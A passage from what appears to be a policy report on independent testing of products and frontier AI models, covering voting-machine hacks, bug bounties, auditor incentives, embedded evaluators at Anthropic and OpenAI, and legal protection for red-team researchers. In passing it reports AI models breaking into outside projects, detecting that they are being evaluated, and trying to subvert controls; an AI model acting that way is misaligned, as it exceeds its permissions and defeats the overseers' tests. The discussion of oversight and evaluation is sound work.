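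Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, ordered a much deeper review of voting machines in 2007. She could compel the makers to cooperate because they needed her approval to sell in the most populous state. The University of California assembled teams and gave them the machines, manuals and source code. Within weeks, the teams had defeated the security of all three systems they attacked, which were made by Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. Bowen withdrew approval of the machines, then restored it with strict conditions. Diebold's and Sequoia's touchscreens were usually limited to one per polling place, mainly for disabled voters.

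The makers objected that no real attacker would have weeks alone with a machine and its source code. Many county officials agreed, partly because they had just bought the machines. The objection is partly right, since poll workers and locks do make an attack harder. But one of the makers' own employees could have had that access. Bowen published the testers' reports and kept the details that would help an attacker in confidential annexes.

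Resistance lasted another decade. In 2017 DEF CON opened a "Voting Village" with more than 25 pieces of election equipment, much of it bought second-hand online. Participants broke into every one, the first in about 90 minutes. Virginia abandoned its remaining paperless machines that September, two months before an election for governor. In 2018 the largest maker, ES&S, warned senators that open hacking events could help foreign spies.

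In 2019 the head of ES&S changed course and announced that the company would stop selling paperless voting machines as a polling place's main equipment. He also asked Congress to require every maker to submit to tougher testing by vetted researchers. A company that has to accept tougher testing has good reason to want its rivals to face it too. In 2023 ES&S and two other makers let researchers examine new equipment at an event the industry organised.

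The share of American votes with no paper record fell from about a fifth in 2016 to roughly 5% in 2020. The tests probably contributed to the drop, but so did Russia's interference in the 2016 election and a new grant from Congress, and it's hard to separate their effects.

### Software flaws

Software companies used to treat people who reported flaws as troublemakers. In 2005 the researcher Michael Lynn planned to show a conference how to take over Cisco's network equipment. Workers tore his slides out of the printed programme. He resigned from his job and gave the talk anyway, and Cisco and his former employer took him to court.

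Companies changed their minds mainly because threats didn't fix the flaws. The Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's products in 2001, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features. Researchers whom a company ignored could also publish their findings. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that, at any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public.

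The practice of paying outsiders to report software flaws spread slowly. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, Mozilla followed in 2004, Google in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. Microsoft did not start until 2013, when brokers and governments were already paying well for flaws in its products. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for flaws in its Chrome browser, about what one full-time researcher would have cost. Outsiders found more than a quarter of the flaws Google fixed in Chrome during that time.

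The US government took up the idea after hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office, a theft it disclosed in 2015. Its pilot, Hack the Pentagon, ran for less than a month in the spring of 2016. More than 1,400 people registered to attack five public websites that held nothing secret, more than 250 sent in a report, and the Pentagon accepted 138 flaws as valid and new. The pilot cost $150,000, or roughly $1,090 per accepted flaw, and about half the money went to rewards. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said that hiring a firm for similar work would have cost more than $1 million, though that was his own department's estimate. The result persuaded officials to go further.

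That November the Pentagon opened a permanent channel for reports about its public systems. It doesn't pay for reports, but it promises not to pursue legal action against people who follow the rules. The channel had received about 50,000 reports by early 2024. In 2020 the government ordered civilian agencies to set up similar channels.

| | Cars | Banks | Voting machines | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
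| What forced change | Road deaths and the 1966 Nader scandal | Thefts and attacks from 2013 | Flaws found in machines bought after the 2000 election | Worms in 2001, and researchers who published flaws |
| Industry's first response | Said safety didn't sell, then complained to the government | Little open protest | Called the tests unrealistic | Lawsuits and threats |
| Who pays | Taxpayers and insurers | The bank | Makers for certification; California ordered its own review; volunteers at DEF CON | The software company or government agency |
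| Who picks the tester | The rating body | The bank, from an accredited list | Makers for certification; the state or organisers for attacks | Nobody; researchers volunteer |
| What the public can read | A grade for each model | An annual summary without names | Reports with some details removed | Many flaws, usually after a fix |
| Measured effect | About 48,000 lives saved, by the insurers' estimate | None published on losses | Fewer paperless votes, with several causes | Faster fixes and cheap discoveries |

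### What recurs

A disaster or scandal came before each change, but it rarely led to good testing by itself. The first published crash ratings came thirteen years after the scandal over General Motors' investigation of Ralph Nader. Florida's disputed vote count in 2000 even made matters worse for a while, because states rushed to buy voting machines that nobody had tried to hack.

Outside testing was helped a great deal when those who paid for it also gained from fewer losses. Insurers have paid for crash tests for three decades, under Republican and Democratic governments, while the federal programme stagnated. Software companies pay for reports of flaws because a flaw costs them more once criminals know about it. Nobody had an equally strong interest in finding flaws in voting machines, since the makers had already been paid and the discovery of flaws would have embarrassed the officials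 who bought the machines.

Regulators mattered most where testers needed the company's permission. Outsiders could buy a car from a dealer, a voting machine on eBay or a copy of Windows in a shop, and test it without asking the maker. But breaking into a bank without its permission is illegal, so bank testing depended on a supervisor that banks were afraid to refuse.

Simple results also helped when testing was meant to influence customers. A car buyer can compare two stars with five without understanding the crash data. Bank customers never see a comparable grade, and CBEST relies on the supervisor to insist that banks fix the weaknesses found.

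Testing became routine in all of these industries, so they can't show how often a scandal leads to no change. Brundage and colleagues looked at a different set of six fields, including food, aviation and consumer products, and similarly concluded that commercial incentives persuaded many manufacturers to have their products tested, but mandates were often necessary to get everyone to take part. They also found cautionary examples in fields with excellent records. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify most of the aircraft itself, and 39% of the Boeing employees acting for the regulator had felt undue pressure. Brundage and colleagues concluded that companies undergoing bank-style attack testing need time to fix flaws in private, but that the findings should eventually become public.

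### Where the comparison with AI fails

A car stays much the same for several years after its crash test, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A test as long as CBEST would have ended long after customers had moved to the newer model. Even without a new model, a company can change the instructions or filters around an old one overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that the findings of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest examining things that change slowly (such as how a company makes safety decisions) at long intervals, reviewing each major release or serious incident as it happens, and using automated checks for the rest. This approach is sensible, but it would cost more than a single crash test.

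AI also has no agreed pass mark. Engineers can measure the force on a crash-test dummy's chest and know roughly how much a person can survive. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model may attack a computer it was told to leave alone. This is less of an obstacle to outside testing than it seems, because CBEST tests banks without a simple pass mark. Its testers report what they managed to do, and an expert supervisor decides whether the repairs are good enough. The lack of a pass mark is a bigger obstacle to getting ordinary customers to punish unsafe models.

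A third difference is that anyone could use a detailed AI finding to cause harm, whereas publishing how a car crumples in a crash doesn't help criminals. Software and election testers faced the same problem and mostly solved it by waiting for a fix before publishing or by removing details, as Bowen did. Waiting works less well for AI, because similar jailbreaks may still work after the fix.

Frontier AI models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, whereas a car normally can't detect a crash test. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI testers would need similar evidence, such as records of how a model behaves with real customers, which only the developer has.

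### Which conditions AI meets

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 worried politicians and helped produce the promises made that autumn. But AI has caused nothing comparable to the road deaths in the United States when Congress first regulated car safety, which numbered about 50,000 a year. Supporters of testing therefore have to rely on smaller incidents, which people forget sooner.

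No group comparable to the car insurers has come forward to pay for AI testing. Developers pay for most outside tests and for rewards to people who report flaws, while insurers are still asking whether they have to cover AI at all. An institute funded by insurers could buy access to released models like any customer and publish grades without permission, but it would need a developer's consent to test a model before release.

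Regulators in some places have power over AI developers. The European Commission can now fine them, which gives it something like the Bank of England's influence over banks. American officials showed in June that they could stop a company from selling a model, but they have published no method for using that power. The Illinois audit is more than a year away.

Buyers of AI models have nothing like a star rating. The British institute's simulations measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects, but a customer couldn't interpret that figure without knowing how the institute had set up the simulations, and would find few comparable figures for rival models.

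AI testing at the end of 2026 therefore looks most like bank testing in its early years, when tests were formally voluntary, banks paid the testers and the public saw almost nothing. Banks took part because they already depended on a supervisor that expected them to. Outside Europe, frontier developers have no such supervisor, and the Accord doesn't create one.

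## Who pays the testers, and who decides what they may see and publish

A British bank chooses and pays the firm that attacks its computers to test their security, but the bank's regulator reads the report. Frontier AI developers mostly deal with their testers without a regulator involved. Whether the public can believe the results therefore depends largely on the terms the two sides negotiate over money, access and publication.

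### How a tester can be swayed without a bribe

A testing firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to report a serious flaw as moderate. A charity that tests for free can still lose access to the developer's models, and with it the research its donors support. A developer can also ask several testers how they would approach the job and hire the one that sounds least demanding.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left to work for companies they had been rating gave those companies inflated ratings before the move, judging by other agencies' ratings. Familiarity seems to affect evaluations too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 factory audits and found that teams reported fewer violations when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, though some of those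 factories may simply have improved.

Suppose a testing firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the client for five years. A harsh report would bring a 40% chance of losing the client, for an expected loss of $2 million. If the firm softened the report, there would be a 3% chance that somebody found out, which would cost it $30 million in lost reputation, for an expected loss of $0.9 million. Softening the report would therefore cost the firm $1.1 million less on average.

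If someone other than the client assigned the testers, a harsh report would cost the firm nothing. Re-checking the firm's work would also encourage honesty. If re-checks raised the chance of catching a softened report to 10%, softening would cost the firm $3 million on average, and it would do better to report honestly even though the client could still drop it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

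The best evidence that such changes work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

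The researchers divided the plants at random. About half carried on as before. For the rest, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a common pool, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if somebody had chosen them to pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old results.

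The plants also reduced their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks or the better fee. The scheme would also be harder to copy for AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a week later, but re-checking a test of an unreleased model requires the developer to let in a second team. And Gujarat had plenty of auditors, while only a handful of groups can currently examine a frontier model in depth.

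### Credit ratings and Enron

Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

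By the 2000s, a bank selling a package of mortgages could show it to several rating agencies and pay only the ones whose ratings it used. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and 83% of that year's top-rated securities were later downgraded, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Bad models of house prices were also to blame. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and regulators never put it into practice.

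In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Andersen's auditors were embedded, as we would now say, with permanent offices in Enron's building and many former colleagues on its staff, but this didn't make them tough on the company.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors does the hiring. Audit firms can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company they audit, and their auditors must wait a year before taking a top finance job there. The Act also created a board to inspect the auditors, funded mostly by a compulsory fee on listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on this board.

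The board still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, though inspectors deliberately pick risky audits and the accounts may have been right anyway. The board has also had trouble with staff moving to a firm it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

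### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Under the Accord, the six signatories are to have an outside auditor or evaluator, but they set the terms themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators into their companies in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for doing so: testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

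| Arrangement | Subject and length | Access | Payment | Limits on publishing | What staff say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research; 12 August to 29 October | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use; since October, six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | None; free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto; METR can disclose that it redacted and whether this mattered | About 15 interviews |
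| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls; four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records | None | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay | OpenAI's general process for confirming remarks |
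| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI's general process for confirming remarks |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models | Mowshowitz likens it to contract work | Goodfire will publish findings as it goes | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

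METR has the best terms of the five at Anthropic, and better terms than it had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier METR engagement in which Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but METR had no guarantee that it wouldn't. The six METR staff who now have wider access use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

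Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, looks less like an outside check than the other three groups at OpenAI. The main readers of its assessments will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, which is useful even if the public learns little from the work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is a fairly good sign of independence.

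### What the public lost to redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

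METR was free to say this, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. That is a real improvement on a contract whose restrictions are secret, because readers know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust, but they still can't check the conclusion.

This would matter less in accounting, where people largely agree on how to check a balance sheet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Two competent evaluators could read the same redacted figures and disagree, and nobody outside would know.

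Still, the public learned something from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that it was plausible the company exceeded two overall. METR worked out from one of the private indicators that the figure was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

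Anthropic also had some control over what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been a harmless reason. But outsiders could learn a lot about a company's priorities from that split, and a company might prefer to describe it in its own words.

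OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep even more out of Transluce's public report. Transluce will study at least one such model but can publish only what it finds about released ones, so the report would omit the worst behaviour if it turned up in an internal-only model. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act.

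OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software researchers have long accepted such delays. The delays work best with a fixed limit, because otherwise a company can keep postponing a report until the model is obsolete.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo can't publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI has a reasonable worry, since an engineer in casual conversation may be wrong or joking. But the rule also lets the company decline to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo's main protection is that it can report the refusal and explain how the refusal weakened its conclusions.

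OpenAI's staff may not want to talk much anyway. The three safety employees it dismissed in the autumn, including Korbak, were accused of sharing information with METR, and the dismissals are still in dispute. NPR reported that the three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that the firings show the danger of letting the industry police itself.

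Any company needs confidentiality rules, and these three may have broken a fair one. Either way, an engineer who has noticed something alarming and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over an evaluator will probably check with a manager before saying anything to Apollo.

### Why METR isn't a bank examiner

In September, Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic and cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The comparison is fair as a description of the work. Large American banks have examiners on the premises all year who read internal documents, question staff, and learn things that a two-week inspection with a checklist would miss.

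Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank examiner, chiefly because METR has close ties to Anthropic. A lesser objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank examiner works for the government. The bank can't send her home or drop one of her questions, and her agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. METR can write a report, but it can't impose fines or order changes. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff did the autumn assessment.

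METR informs the public better than a bank examiner does, though, because banking law keeps most examiners' findings confidential. But an examiner can force a bank to fix a problem, while Anthropic can ignore a problem that METR makes public.

Legal power does not guarantee a tough examiner either. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman, and she later released secret recordings of their meetings. The New York Fed rejected her account. Banks have also switched regulators in search of easier supervision. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

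### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. Developers don't own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits more than one organisation and lets them report where they disagree.
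- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. Redactions have a time limit and protect only such things as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators don't face lawsuits or lose their funding because of an unflattering result.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and can talk to employees candidly and one to one.

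The companies have done best at using several evaluators. OpenAI uses four. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face and others, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Accenture is an awkward choice under the letter's rule on independence. In December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff on Claude. A consulting firm that makes money by installing a developer's product has a lot to lose from a report that scares off customers. METR and Transluce, which take no fee, come much closer to meeting the rule.

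METR's access at Anthropic comes close, but Transluce's and Apollo's access at OpenAI falls well short. On transparency, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models clearly goes beyond a time-limited redaction of secrets. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because the letter lets companies protect their intellectual property and only Anthropic and METR know what was removed.

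Protection from retaliation is the weakest point. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which helps during the six weeks. But it hopes to be invited back next year, which gives it a reason to avoid disputes.

Several signatories later accepted less than they had asked for. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter, in a personal capacity, two months before Transluce announced its pilot. They were probably right to take the deal, since they would otherwise have seen nothing. But it shows how little bargaining power testers have when only the developer can grant access.

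The letter recommends AEF-1, a standard also from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it, and Transluce will follow it in documenting its working conditions at OpenAI. A common format makes it easier to compare contracts and notice a missing right. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on it.

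### METR's money and friends

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It depends on donors, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre. Donor funding gives METR more freedom than most evaluators to offend a company.

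Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large AI funder then called Open Philanthropy, supported the organisation that METR spun out of. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly stopped taking money directly from Coefficient, but it recently received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits he can't prove it.

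METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal tie to a client would have to step aside. That rule is hard to apply strictly in AI testing, because most of the people who can do the work have studied, lived or worked with one another. But working in such a small field also makes it easy to be lenient with a friend without noticing.

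Free use of models is worth money too. METR used most of what Anthropic supplied for the autumn assessment to analyse data, which seems fair, since an auditor doesn't normally pay to use a client's equipment. But companies also give METR tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, for its general research and engineering. That is closer to a donation, and METR could remove any doubt this raises by publishing what the tokens would have cost.

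*Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives METR's best answer to the charge that it is a poor auditor. It explains that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight, and that it would be glad to help governments or other auditors use its methods. This answers Gyges on METR's honesty. It also strengthens his point about Anthropic, because the company compared METR's role to a bank supervisor's.

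METR handled one conflict of interest in a reassuring way. A member of the assessment team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI has partly addressed the same problem. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

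### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who gains control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fee | The developer, unless somebody else picks the tester | The tester wants to be hired again, and the developer can shop around |
| Philanthropists | The tester and its donors | There are few big donors, some have stakes in AI companies, and they can lose interest |
| The industry, through a levy | Whoever collects and spends the levy | Companies may come to dominate that body, and those that never join pay nothing |
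| Insurers | The insurers | They care about losses they have to pay for, and many don't yet know whether they cover AI |
| Taxpayers | Ministers and officials | Budgets, priorities and openness change with the government |

Philanthropy has worked better than one might expect, producing groups that can publish unwelcome findings without losing their funding. But donors can't get these groups access to a company's systems if the company refuses. Insurers have paid for American crash tests for decades, though they didn't need carmakers' permission because they could buy the cars.

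A compulsory levy would come closest to the system in Gujarat. The hypothetical firm in the earlier examples sells $20 billion of services a year, so a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million from it alone, enough for four outside tests at $5 million each. An independent body could spend the money, assign the testers and send a second team to re-check some of the work. The reason for the levy is to take the choice of tester away from the firm, which would mind that more than the small cost.

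Assigning testers at random would achieve little while only three or four groups can do the work, because a developer would get the same testers every other year. A levy could also pay to train new testers. But a levy would need a law or a firmer agreement than the Accord, and the body that spent the money would need some protection from the companies that supplied it. Until then, philanthropic money with published contract terms is probably the best option.

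### How to tell whether a tester is independent

Brundage and colleagues suggest four assurance levels for grading audits by how much confidence they can support. Level 1 is a time-limited check of particular systems. Level 2 also examines the company's practices and gives auditors more of its private information. Level 3 requires longer and deeper access, so that auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Level 4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper treats Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Transluce's six weeks look like Level 1, while METR's work at Anthropic is probably nearer to Level 2.

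The levels describe how hard an auditor looked. An auditor with excellent access can still soften its criticism, so evidence of independence has to come from what testers do over several years.

Results that cluster just under a threshold are one warning sign, as they were in Gujarat. A single estimate of 1.97 is not evidence of anything improper, particularly since METR published it and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It would be more suspicious if, year after year, every developer's models came out slightly below the level that would require expensive safeguards.

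A second team, with a different funder and the same access, could repeat part of an assessment without the first team knowing which part. If the two teams usually agreed, outsiders could trust both teams' findings more, including findings based on evidence that outsiders can't see.

A log of access requests would also help. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did the same, readers could see whether a company granted less access after a bad report.

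The most convincing sign would be an evaluator that embarrasses a company and gets the same or better access the next time. The British institute has done this with OpenAI. In November, METR contradicted Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. METR's next assessment will show whether Anthropic still gives it access on the same terms, and whether it can finally check how the company divides its computing power.

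## Legal risks for outside testers and for companies that learn of flaws

METR and Apollo Research attack models under agreements that allow it. Most people who want to test a chatbot have no such agreement, and they can lose their accounts or be sued for running similar tests. Companies also take a legal risk, because if a tester documents a flaw, people the product later harms can use the document to show that the company knew about it.

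Lawyers for outside testers and for companies can therefore have good reasons to advise against testing. The legal risk to outside testers is easier to address, since developers could remove most of it by rewriting their own terms.

### How a good-faith tester can get into trouble

Suppose a nurse suspects that a popular chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose of a drug to anyone who claims to be a doctor. She opens an account and spends an evening trying to make it do so.

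She may well have broken the developer's terms of service. These usually require customers to follow a usage policy, which lists the kinds of output they mustn't try to get and rarely makes a clear exception for people who want to report a problem. The developer can close her account or, though this is much less likely, sue her for breach of contract. Even losing the account can be serious for a professional researcher who needs it for other work.

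Laws against hacking are more frightening because breaking them can lead to prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed their authorised access, and it lets those who suffer a loss sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the ban on exceeding access narrowly. It ruled that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to use it. The ruling helps the nurse, who was allowed to use the chatbot, though it helps her less if one of her prompts brings up another customer's medical record.

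The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, a nurse who tests whether an AI system gives bad medical advice might not be doing security research, whereas someone who shows that strangers can read customers' files clearly is. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher.

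Testers can face liability under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is also copyrighted, and researchers worried that a jailbreak would count as breaking a lock. They asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department supported them, as did NTIA, the federal agency that the office must consult.

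The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, but its reason was mostly good news for testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, written by people close to the lobbying, explains that the office did not think Section 1201 covered the usual methods, such as jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) added that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

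According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, blamed the researchers' difficulties on companies' control of their platforms. That is true of the nurse, since no copyright exemption would reopen her account. But researchers who break encryption to study something other than security could still be liable.

The U.S. Copyright Office considers new exemptions every three years, and the next round is under way. *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' first comments and 22 February 2027 for opponents. Any exemption would start in late 2027, and by then the models researchers want to study today will be out of date.

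### What seven developers offered in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected independent safety research. Some companies had promised not to sue people who looked for traditional security holes, but those promises generally didn't cover research on jailbreaks, hate speech and other faults in a model's output. Meta and Anthropic also kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers had to rely on the judgement of a company whose flaws they might have exposed.

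Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of other people's work. The company suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It also warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

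Fear of losing their accounts led some researchers to choose harmless topics over important ones, or to show their results only to close contacts. Much of the work used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download and test them without risking an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such research, so it leaves out anyone the risks had put off entirely.

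A company can also use the legal threat to serve its other interests. Longpre and colleagues note that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

### Safe harbours since then

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour for good-faith researchers. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers and would waive the terms that forbid their work. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would reopen any it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

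A company can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, so someone who used a jailbreak to steal data would not qualify. But a filter can't detect why somebody sent a prompt, so some honest researchers would still lose their accounts and have to appeal. Universities or non-profits could prevent this by vetting people in advance, although a professor would probably get their approval more easily than a nurse.

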